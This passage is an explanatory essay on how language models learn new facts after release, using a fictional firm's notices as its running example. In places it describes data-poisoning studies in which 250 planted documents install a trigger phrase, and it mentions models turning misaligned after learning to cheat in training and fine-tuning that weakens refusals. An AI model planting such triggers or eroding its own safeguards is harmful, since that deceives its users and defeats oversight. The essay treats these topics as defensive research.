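Gao and colleagues found much less stability with the same model. After ROME edits about realistic changes, it gave the new answer 90.3% of the time when it answered immediately and 5.3% when it reasoned first. With implausible facts, even their own method fell from 89.0% to 43.6% on questions that depended on the fact when the model was trained only on final answers. In one case, the model's output stated the new fact, labeled it "fictional" and returned to the old one. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well raised accuracy to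 83.0%. The contrast probably reflects both the facts used and the amount of support for them, since training on thousands of documents gives a model many details that support a claim.

Training on documents does not guarantee consistency either. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that in early experiments, beliefs trained from documents appeared reliably in answers to direct questions but often did not appear in practical tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that such beliefs did not prevent models from becoming more broadly misaligned after learning to cheat in training.

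Training can make models believe facts in the prompt more firmly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on documents that matched facts listed in their instructions. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned the facts when users pushed back over several turns.

#### What makes a belief firm, and what it costs

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Using more prompts barely changed the model's answers to direct questions about the fact in the documents, but it greatly improved the model's use of that fact in other contexts. Documents that were consistent and stated the fact clearly also helped. Naming well-known people and institutions as sources made no difference, so a model's firm belief is not evidence that its source was reliable.

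The belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Generating the full set cost about $80 per fact with one model and $16 with a cheaper one, which is expensive for a notice of about 36 words.

A model trained on a lot of text about one subject may bring it up unprompted. One model had learned that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had performed very well in trials. When a user asked how US regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases, it offered Relyvrio as an example. Adding ordinary web pages to the training text reduced these mentions. Starting every synthetic document with a special tag, which the model saw but did not learn to produce, also reduced them because the model linked the subject to the tag. The final models still mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

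## Checking what is read and what the update did

A model can learn a false notice as thoroughly as a true one, so someone has to check the notice before training. They also have to check the model afterwards, because training on even an accurate notice can damage it. Each check catches failures that the other misses. If a prankster wrote the Brellin notice and the model learned it well, the model would pass any test based on the notice. If the notice is genuine but the model now names Ines Okoye as the head of every firm, checking the source again would not catch the error.

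### NELL, a program that read the web

In January 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner. It read web pages around the clock and stored what it found in a database of beliefs. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe its first 67 days. The researchers gave it 123 categories, such as cities and companies, and 55 relations, such as who heads which company, with 10 to 15 examples of each. Four programs then proposed new beliefs:

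- A pattern learner searched 2 billion sentences for phrases such as "mayor of X".
- A list reader collected names from lists and tables on web pages.
- A classifier judged names by their form, including capital letters and endings.
- A rule learner inferred new relations from those already in the database.

NELL accepted a candidate if one program gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several programs proposed it with lower probabilities. One of these programs, the pattern learner, calculated the probability as 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of trusted patterns in which the name occurred. Three patterns give 0.875 and four give 0.9375, so a name needed at least four patterns to be accepted on this program's evidence alone.

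Candidates also had to satisfy constraints between categories. NELL would not accept something as a city if it had already accepted it as a member of a category that excludes cities. Relations had to connect the right kinds of things, so "Ines Okoye heads Brellin" required evidence that Okoye is a person and Brellin a company. These constraints would catch a notice that named a river as the head of the firm, but they could not determine whether the head was Okoye or Reiss.

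#### How errors fed on themselves

NELL accepted 242,453 beliefs in this period. Human judges checked 100 from each third of the run:

| Rounds of reading | Beliefs accepted | Correct in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

A sample of 100 leaves each percentage uncertain by up to about 10 points, but the decline is much larger. Carlson and colleagues attribute part of it to NELL finding the easiest facts first. The rest came from earlier mistakes that caused new ones.

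For example, NELL had correctly recorded cookies as baked goods. Web pages also use the phrase "cookies are enabled in" when describing browsers, so the pattern learner adopted "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good and proposed "persistent cookies". The classifier had learned that names ending in "cookies" are usually baked goods, so it gave the same label. Because both programs supported the label, NELL accepted a piece of browser data as food.

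Requiring two programs to agree works well when their errors are independent. If each is wrong about 10% of the time, both will be wrong about 1% of the time. In this case, though, both had learned from the same earlier belief, so their agreement added little evidence. Two news sites that copied the same false report about Brellin would create the same problem.

The measured precision also depended on what the judges counted as correct. They accepted facts that had once been true, because NELL did not record dates. Every belief they sampled about who heads which company passed, and "Paul Reiss heads Brellin" would have passed too. This early version of NELL also never removed a belief it had accepted.

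#### What human correction achieved

NELL later gained more ways to read, and it could lower its confidence in old beliefs or delete them. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that by July 2017 it held about 117 million beliefs, 3.81 million of them with high confidence. More than a million constraints linked its learning tasks.

People sent NELL 85,088 corrections during its first 802 rounds of reading, nearly all pointing out false beliefs. This comes to only 2.4 a month for each category or relation. Project members supplied most of the corrections in the first two years, and website visitors and Twitter followers supplied most of the later ones.

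To measure progress, Mitchell and colleagues retrained NELL from databases saved at 12 points in its history and checked about 11,000 of its predictions by hand. The accuracy of its most confident predictions rose over the years, even as corrections became less frequent. The study didn't test a version of NELL that ran without corrections, so it can't show how much of the improvement the corrections caused.

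Precision also varied widely around this average. It was well above 95% for rivers and body parts but well below 50% for machine learning authors, a category in which NELL often included computer scientists from other fields. With high confidence, NELL also classified phrases ending in "layer", including "cloud layer", as positions in a sports team. No constraint ruled this out, and NELL had no easy way to detect the mistake.

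### Tay and the question of who may teach

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. In its apology, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users and admitted it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

Some of Tay's worst messages were plain repetition, since it would repeat a sentence on request. Microsoft did not publish how much of the rest came from learning, so Tay is weaker evidence about learning from users than its reputation suggests. It does show what can happen when strangers can influence a system's output and that output reaches the public without an effective check.

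A system can limit this risk by restricting who may teach it what. Brellin's assistant could accept news of a leadership change only from the firm's official notices. The engineers who use the word "glimp" are better authorities on its meaning than the head office. The assistant should change a definition only after several engineers agree, preferably in separate conversations, because one prankster can repeat the same claim many times.

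### How few planted documents are enough

Large models train on far more text than people can read. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many harmful documents it takes to affect a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt.

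Souly and colleagues found that 100 planted documents were too few to give a model the behaviour an attacker wanted, but 250 were enough for every size of model, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would have been 260 million tokens. The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. Further training on clean text weakened a planted behaviour, but only slowly.

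Anthropic carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, which earlier work had found harder to plant. Later results support this caution. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 250 documents had no measurable effect on models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights after the later stages of training. The behaviour in that study was more complex than producing gibberish.

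Planted opinions also fade with further training, though not completely. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that included planted text favouring one company over a competitor, which clearly shifted the models' preferences. After they trained the models to follow instructions using clean data, about 40% of the effect survived in a model with 65 million weights, and less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

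A reading module may not get this protection. In both studies, training after the planted text removed its effect before any release. A module that trains a released model on new text every night may have no such stage afterwards. Each night's text is also much smaller than a pretraining collection, so a few planted documents could make up much of it.

Adding clean text is not a dependable defence either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean examples can strengthen a planted behaviour, although a large enough number of them weakens it again when there are few planted examples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the effect of planted text changes during training. A test at one stage may therefore not predict the result at another.

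### Documents marked as false

Experiments show that if the reading module suspects a notice is a hoax, adding a warning before training on it usually doesn't stop the model from believing the hoax.

In some experiments, Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every synthetic document they used to implant false beliefs in models. The short version said that someone had inserted the document to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. The warnings weakened belief in obvious errors but had little or no effect on belief in plausible claims. When the researchers asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised them as false, but they apparently did not apply this ability during training.

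The next-token loss is a likely explanation. A warning takes up a few sentences, while the document may repeat the false claim dozens of times, and training rewards the model for predicting every repetition. The model can reach a low loss without learning to mention the warning when someone asks about the claim later.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tested this with Qwen3-8B and stories such as one in which the singer Ed Sheeran wins the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The table shows the percentage of answers that correctly identified the invented material as fictional:

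| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without a warning | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents with warnings before and after | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Penman's method, without warnings | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |

Penman's method, Goggles, leaves the text unchanged and uses a set of small networks to adjust the gradients that reach a LoRA adapter while it trains on a document. Penman trained these networks beforehand so that a model with the finished adapter would answer like one whose prompt explained that the document was fictional. The networks work on new documents without further training, and the developer can remove them once the adapter is finished. The model's scores on two general tests stayed at or above their original level.

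Preparing Goggles for one kind of label took about 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, and Penman tested the method only on Qwen3-8B. Ordinary context distillation did at least as well on the first two stories, but it needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject. Goggles also can't detect a hoax, so someone still has to decide which documents to treat as fiction.

Until such methods mature, a developer should not train a model on a doubtful notice. The notice can stay in a searchable store with its warning attached, since models usually follow a clear warning in the prompt.

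### Correcting a falsehood that got in

A developer who discovers a hoax after training might train the model on the truth and ask it the original question again. Tests in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) show that a correct answer after this retraining can be misleading.

Researchers trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then used the models in a guessing game. To choose among eight city cards, a simple program sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. Any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer cannot change the choice.

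Eight models preferred the false capital to the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons, but the false capital won only 2.7% to 21.3% of the games. Direct questions therefore exaggerated how much the falsehood affected the models' decisions. After correction, they understated its remaining effect. One model that had learned false statements in place of true ones, and was then trained on the truth, preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. Yet the program picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. With a model that had never learned the falsehoods, the figure was 88.4% after the same correction.

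The corrected model's yes-or-no answers had become nearly useless, and in most of its losses the program picked a city other than the false capital. The damage was much smaller when the original training had placed the false statements beside the true ones, with 82.7% of games still correct after correction. These results come from three runs, so they show that correction can fail badly, but not how often it does. In one experiment, training on unrelated text instead of corrections increased the number of false answers from 121 to 146 out of 165.

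Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three for models trained on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so searching for that number would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

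### What an update can do to other answers

Learning from accurate text can also have harmful side effects, such as the forgetting and the tendency to give the most recently learned answer described earlier. Two others are easy to miss because they appear in answers to questions unrelated to the new text.

#### More invented answers

Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that models learned unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning, and that the more of them a model learned, the more often it gave wrong answers about facts it had known before. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) confirmed this with a controlled comparison. A model first learned the form of the questions and reached 93% accuracy on familiar facts that were not in its training set. As it began to learn the new facts, this accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed stable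 when the researchers left out the new facts, so the decline came from learning them rather than from fine-tuning itself.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews possible reasons. One earlier study found that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, which fits the wrong answers in O'Neill's experiment. Another found that models respond to unfamiliar questions as they learned to respond to unfamiliar training examples. If every training question about an unfamiliar firm has a confident answer, the model is trained to name a head for unfamiliar firms.

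Gekhman and colleagues limited the harm by stopping training early, before the model had learned most of the new facts. A reading module can't rely on this, because its purpose is to learn new facts. The developer can at least include questions with no known answer, such as why Reiss left Brellin, in both the training material and the tests.

#### Weaker refusals

Before release, developers train models to refuse harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several studies that found later fine-tuning can weaken these refusals, even when it uses ordinary instruction data that contains nothing harmful. Researchers usually measure the effect as the percentage of harmful requests that receive an unsafe answer. This percentage should be close to zero before the update.

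The model still seems to recognise harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning weakens its refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a simple classifier could still use the model's internal numbers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that the fine-tuning disrupts the later part of the model's calculation, which turns this recognition into a refusal. This would also explain why developers can often restore the refusals. A competing explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which makes it easy to undo.

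Studies have linked the damage to training examples that resemble harmful ones, to unusual examples, and to general instructions more than to narrow tasks. The last finding is a problem because questions with helpful answers are among the best ways to teach a model new facts. A developer who turns the Brellin notice into such questions should therefore test refusals as well, even though the notice has nothing to do with them.

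### A procedure for each update

Brellin could handle a monthly update of its assistant as follows:

1. **Check the sources.** A person or a program confirms that each notice comes from someone with the authority to make its claims, and records the date and source.
2. **Set questions aside.** Someone who has not seen the training material writes questions about the notices, including ones that apply the facts and ones the notices cannot answer. The old model takes the test first.
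3. **Run regression tests.** These are fixed tests of what the system could do before. They should cover older notices, general knowledge, the heads of other firms, following instructions, using text in the prompt and refusing harmful requests.
4. **Release in stages.** A few employees use the new version while the rest keep the old one. The developer compares their complaints and a sample of the answers before giving it to everyone.
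5. **Keep a way back.** The developer stores the old weights, the new adapter if there is one, and a list of the texts in every update.

The regression tests are more informative if the developer also trains a control model for the same number of steps on other text. Tian and Rizoiu used this method to separate the effect of false statements from the effect of training itself:

total change = (control − original) + (updated − control).

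In one experiment, a model's score on a general test fell by 4.39 points after training on false statements about capitals. A control model's score fell by 4.08 points after training on true statements, so the false content accounted for only 0.31 points of the drop. If Brellin's developers saw a similar result, they should change the learning rate or add replay, since replacing the notices would hardly help.

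In the same experiment, scores fell by at least 10 points in five of the test's 57 subjects, including anatomy and elementary mathematics, so the developer should also compare scores subject by subject.

A simple calculation helps to tell a real loss from chance. Suppose that, of 1,000 old questions, the update spoils 60 answers and corrects 45. If losses and gains were equally likely, the difference divided by the square root of the total,

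(60 − 45) / √(60 + 45) ≈ 1.46,

would exceed 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time. A value of 1.46 is therefore weak evidence of an overall decline. The 60 spoiled answers still deserve attention, because some may concern something important, such as how to shut down a pump.

The developer has to be able to undo a bad update. If the developer has merged it into the weights, undoing it means loading a copy saved before the merge. That also removes every later update, so the developer needs the list of texts to repeat those updates without the bad notice. The failed corrections in the guessing game are a good reason to do this instead of trying to correct the error with more training.

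### What a passed test leaves unproved

A test supports conclusions only about questions like the ones in it. Suppose the updated model answers 300 randomly chosen questions without an error. If its true error rate is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives q ≈ 0.01, so the test cannot rule out an error rate of about 1% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an assistant that handles 50,000 questions a month would make about 500 errors.

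This calculation also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and planted behaviour is designed to break that assumption. The models in Souly's study wrote normal text until the planted phrase appeared, so even a very large set of ordinary questions would probably have missed the problem. Checking and recording the sources is the better defence, because the developer can then at least trace strange behaviour back to them.

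Staged release has a similar gap. If only one request in 10,000 triggers a fault, a trial with 500 requests will miss it about 95% of the time. A developer can reduce this risk by running both the old and new versions on a larger sample of past requests, without showing users the new answers, and reviewing the cases where the answers differ.

### When the system writes its own exam

Having the model write the test questions, as the SEAL paper suggests, saves time, but the questions can repeat the model's own misreadings. For example, a model that misreads "glimp" as a power surge could put that mistake in both its training material and its test questions. It would then score 100%, which would show only that training had taught it the misreading.

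Mitchell and colleagues write that a learning system can check whether its beliefs are consistent but has no direct way to check whether they are correct. NELL relied on consistency because it had few other guides, and its mistaken belief about persistent cookies passed the consistency checks.

Agreement between independent judges can help, however. Suppose three programs classify statements as true or false, each is right more often than chance, and their errors are independent. If programs 1 and 2 have accuracies p₁ and p₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

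a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

This can be rewritten as 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). With three programs there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies, which gives

2p₁ − 1 = √[(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)].

If the first program agrees with the other two on 74% and 66% of the statements, and those two agree with each other on 62%, the result is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so the first program is 90% accurate. This calculation doesn't require anyone to provide correct answers. NELL's researchers used a version that allows for some shared errors, and for 15 categories its estimates were within 0.01 of the true accuracy on average. They had not yet added it to NELL.

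The method overestimates accuracy if the judges share more errors than it assumes. Three copies of the same language model would agree on "power surge", and the method would rate them as highly accurate. A different model or a rule that compares each definition with the original notice would be a better judge, but the notice itself may still be false.

Even fair test questions tend to overstate a model's accuracy if the developer uses them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of an update all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each takes a test of 100 questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If chance affects each version independently, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. The developer should therefore test the chosen version again on questions not used in the choice, and keep those questions out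 of the text the model reads later.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that continue to learn, but they apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They would not normally cover an assistant that explains company slang.

A provider must assess a high-risk system before putting it on the market and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, a change to a learning system or its performance does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

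Article 15 requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. NELL's mistake about cookies is a harmless example of a system learning from its own errors. In hiring, a program that rejected a group of applicants and later learned from the firm's hiring records could reinforce its own bias. Article 15 also requires protection against planted training data where appropriate.

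Under the original Act, most of these duties would apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration applies a similar idea to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024, which it reissued in August 2025. The guidance asks for three things:

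- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

Once the agency has authorised the device and its plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, a plan for software that detects bleeding in brain scans might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided that the new version misses no more cases than the old one on a fixed test set. That plan would not cover extending the software to detect tumours.

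Both sets of rules suit planned retraining better than a system that learns from new text as it appears. A provider cannot list future facts, but it can specify the permitted sources, the largest acceptable loss on each regression test and the conditions for returning to the old version. The AI Act doesn't state how precise such a description has to be, and "the system will learn from new documents" could well be too vague to count as a change determined in advance.

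## Whether learning by reading leads to self-improvement

A system that learns the Brellin notice and passes every check is more up to date. Some writers think reading could take a system much further, because it could use what it has read to become more capable, then use that capability to read better, and so on. Whether this can happen depends on what kind of improvement reading brings.

Reading new text could improve an AI system in three ways. The system knows more if it can recall a fact it couldn't before, such as a person's name. It can do more with its knowledge if it succeeds at tasks it used to fail, such as working out from a log why pumps keep restarting. It has become better at learning if it learns more from a later text than it would have learned from that text before, using the same amount of computation.

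Only becoming better at learning can feed on itself. A model that learns a thousand facts every day grows steadily, like a library that buys a thousand books a day. Its growth speeds up only if today's learning makes tomorrow's more productive. Suppose the system reads equally difficult batches of text and gains an amount a from the first. If each batch yields r times as much as the one before,

total after n batches = a(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)).

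With a = 10, twenty batches give a total of 200 if r is 1, about 573 if r is 1.1, and about 88 if r is 0.9. If r is below 1, the total cannot exceed a/(1 − r), however much the system reads.

When Liu and colleagues taught a small model four sets of invented facts, r was about 0.84, indicating a decline rather than compounding. However, recall of invented facts is a crude measure, and the compressed weights accounted for part of the decline.

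### The argument for compounding

The case for self-improvement through reading needs five premises:

1. Texts hold knowledge that the system lacks.
2. The system can extract this knowledge.
3. The knowledge raises the system's ability.
4. Greater ability makes the system a better reader.
5. The returns do not fade before the process has gone far.

A system could meet the first three conditions and still improve only as fast as someone supplied it with text. The fourth condition allows what the system learns to lead to further learning, and the fifth determines how far that process can go.

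### How much is left to read

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a strong version of the first premise in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to one chapter, sets out his basic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make a system smarter. Bostrom thought it might be very low for what he called content, because people have already written so much of it down. He imagined a program that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of software that processes hundreds of millions of web pages. Such a program could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks.

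A participant in the reading group asked why a program that could read this well would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read. Another comment pointed out that a program can make the gain from reading all that text only once. In reply, someone suggested that weaker programs might be unable to read at all, so the ability could arrive suddenly, with all the text still unread. The same person conceded that this doesn't explain why the ability would arrive suddenly.

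Language models have developed much as the objection predicted. They learn to read by training on trillions of tokens, so they have already trained on most of Bostrom's library before release. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that leading models will have trained on all publicly available human text by 2028. That leaves private documents such as Brellin's memos, older texts that the model has absorbed poorly, and whatever people and machines write next. The first premise is still true, but the supply of new knowledge now depends mainly on how fast people and machines produce it.

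Bostrom also noted that fast reading is of little use without a large and lasting memory. That requirement is a serious obstacle for methods that store new information in the weights, because later updates often cause a model to lose facts it learned earlier.

### What it takes to use human knowledge

The second premise requires a system to understand what people have written. Jilk (2017), in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, argues that an intelligence explosion, a runaway series of ever more intelligent machines, could not sustain itself without humanlike concepts and language. Each machine in the series would have to design a better one without human help. If it could not use human knowledge, it would first have to rediscover much of it.

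Jilk describes a concept as a word linked in both directions to a rich and fuzzy body of experience. Seeing a building can call up the word "bank", and the word can call up marble halls, mortgages and money. People can also reason with the words alone.

His main example is the speed of light. Suppose a machine has every equation of physics, each thoroughly explained. To use the equations, it has to know what "light" refers to. Examples such as the sun, lightning and fire are not enough, because the machine must recognise what they have in common. It must also recognise the instruments that produce and measure light, and understand the words that explain them. A programmer could enter the speed of light as a number, but the same problem would arise with the next concept.

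In 2017, Jilk judged that no AI system had this ability. Today's language models can follow an explanation of light, apply it to a new problem and relate it to a photograph, so they seem to meet much of his condition. But Jilk claimed only that the ability is necessary. This explains why earlier programs could not have become more intelligent by reading, but it is no reason to think that a system with the ability will.

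The second premise is therefore well supported for text in the context window, but less so for text trained into the weights, because models often recite facts learned in training that they cannot combine.

### When knowledge becomes ability

New knowledge makes a system more capable when it lacked only a fact or rule. An assistant that reads the definition of "glimp" can interpret a fault log that it could not before. Such knowledge helps much less when a task requires practice. One participant in the reading group objected that people learn mainly from practical experience, including setbacks, and that reading supplies only theory. Tang and colleagues' fine-tuned model, for example, could identify the tool that would download an Instagram post but could not handle an error from that tool.

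### Whether a better learner can train itself

SEAL rewards a model for writing better study material, so it directly tests whether a model can become better at learning. Zweiger and colleagues found diminishing returns after two rounds. They suggest that the model quickly settled on a style that breaks a passage into simple, easily learned facts. This would explain the diminishing returns, since further rewording helps little once every fact has its own clear sentence.

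A second experiment tested a different kind of learning, using puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning in which a few examples show how one coloured grid turns into another. Before each attempt at a puzzle, a Llama model with about a billion weights chose how to train itself on the examples. It could add rotated or reflected copies of them, set the learning rate and choose how many times to go through the data. It made five attempts at each of eight new puzzles.

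In a test of eight puzzles, 20% of attempts succeeded without SEAL's reinforcement learning and 72.5% succeeded with it. The best human-designed settings solved all eight, but only because the researchers had left out puzzles that those settings could not solve. The model became much better at choosing how to learn, but it did not surpass the human-designed settings, and the test was very small.

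In both experiments, the improvement came from graded tests with known answers. The experiments don't show whether remembering the passages would have made the model a better reader, because SEAL discards what the model learned from each one.

Šnajdr and colleagues made small models better at using reference material, but they too relied on graded practice. O'Neill's twenty writes made the model worse at using facts in its prompt.

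Knowledge can improve reading in a more ordinary way. Once the system knows what a glimp is, it can learn from every memo that uses the word. These gains compound, but only on a small scale, because after the system has learned most of Brellin's vocabulary, another definition makes few more memos readable.

### A model that changed its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct form of self-improvement. The researchers gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice math problems. The model could write programs that changed the weights, run itself up to 20 times to test a change, and inspect the internal numbers it produced while answering. The software blocked gradients and optimizers, so the model had to work out every change itself.

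The model found that most of its completed answers were right, but that it often ran out of tokens before it finished. In one session, it compared 20 finished answers with 20 unfinished ones and calculated the direction, u, in which their internal numbers differed on average. It then changed two matrices in an early layer:

W′ = W − 0.05uuᵀW.

The edit reduces the matrix's output along the direction u by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. It is a rank-one change, like ROME's edits, but here the model chose the direction, the layer and the strength. The model's accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

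Later sessions added a safeguard. Before the model could submit an edit, software tested it once on practice problems that the model could not see, and the model then decided whether to keep it. Five of the first eight sessions ended with no edit submitted. In three of them, the model had rejected everything it tried, and in the other two it withdrew its edit after the test showed a gain of only 0.2 percentage points. These are the other three:

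| Session | Change to the weights | Gain in the safeguard test | Accuracy on the 490 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A setting in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | One direction in the last layer | 6.6 points | 61.3% |
| 8 | A small change to the same kind of setting in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 63.8% |

The 6.6-point gain in accuracy in session 8 is too large to be due to chance. But the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell by 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, so finishing more answers could account for the whole gain.

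The safeguard test was only a rough guide to how much an edit would help on the new problems. It gave the edits from sessions 1 and 8 the same score, but one barely helped and the other helped a lot. To save time, the test allowed much shorter answers than the final evaluation did.

Smaller models failed to improve themselves by editing. The 2B model made no edit. The 4B model's changes reduced its score to zero, and it eventually withdrew them. The 9B model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues found that the smaller models tended to guess at changes, while the largest took measurements and abandoned ideas that failed its tests.

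In another experiment, the researchers used noise to overwrite eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27B model, which left the copy unable to solve any problems. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, but it also changed 19 healthy matrices. Together, these changes restored the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The change to the faulty matrix alone would have restored it to 55.0%.

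These results show that a model can improve itself without gradient training, but not that the gains from reading compound. The model read no new texts, and it relied on practice problems with known answers. Each session also began from the base weights, so session 8 did not build on the improvement from session 2. A test of compounding would have the edited model run the next session on itself, which Fan and colleagues suggest as future work. If the edited model found better edits than the original could, that would support the fourth premise.

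### The bootstrap fallacy

The history of AI gives reason to doubt the fifth premise. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) traces the hope for self-improving machines to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to program a machine like a child's mind and then educate it. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped found the field, listed self-improvement as a subject for study. Over the following decades, programs that could learn repeatedly stopped improving at a disappointing level. Some researchers concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one could the bootstrap fallacy.

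Hall examines several arguments for this conclusion. Animals learn, but a chimpanzee will never build a machine as intelligent as itself. Humans learn far more, yet individuals settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world and do not become exponentially more intelligent. AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat, came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but their progress also stopped.

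A more theoretical argument starts from inductive bias, the tendency of any learner to prefer some patterns over others. A learner needs these preferences because limited data always fits many patterns. Stronger preferences let it learn faster but make it more likely to miss patterns it does not expect. If every practical learner has a strong bias, no practical learner can learn everything.

Hall's best reply is to point to the scientific community. An individual scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, and may hold on to a mistaken theory for life. Science as a whole has no obvious limit of this kind, because different people start with different biases and some of them find an approach that fits the facts. The community has also improved its own tools and methods for centuries. Hall argues that if engineers can build a machine as able as a human researcher, they can build a community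 of such machines.

This is a good reply to the claim that unlimited improvement is impossible, but it gives only limited support to the idea that a system can improve through reading alone. Scientists also run experiments, which can show that everything they have read on a subject is wrong. And a thousand copies of one language model share most of their biases, so they would be much less varied than a thousand scientists. A community of machines would need different models, different evidence or both.

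Hall did not expect self-improvement to be sudden. He thought machines would first have to reach the level of research scientists and work together in large numbers. He also expected early human-level systems to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming was one of the first skilled jobs language models learned to do well. His point about researchers has held up better, since AI now contributes most to its own development by helping with research.

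Hall also separates speed from ability. A machine that reads a book in one second may progress faster but still be unable to form certain ideas, however many books it reads.

### Judging its own work

A system that learns from its own output has to tell good output from bad. Suppose a share p of its answers are right. It keeps a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, then trains on what it kept. The share of right answers in its training material is

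pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose a fraction p of a model's answers are correct, and a filter keeps a fraction a of the correct answers and b of the wrong ones for training. If p = 0.6, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, about 82% of the training material is correct, compared with 60% of the model's usual output. On harder questions, p might be 0.2, a 0.6 and b 0.5, and then only 23% of the material is correct. If a equals b, filtering doesn't improve the material.

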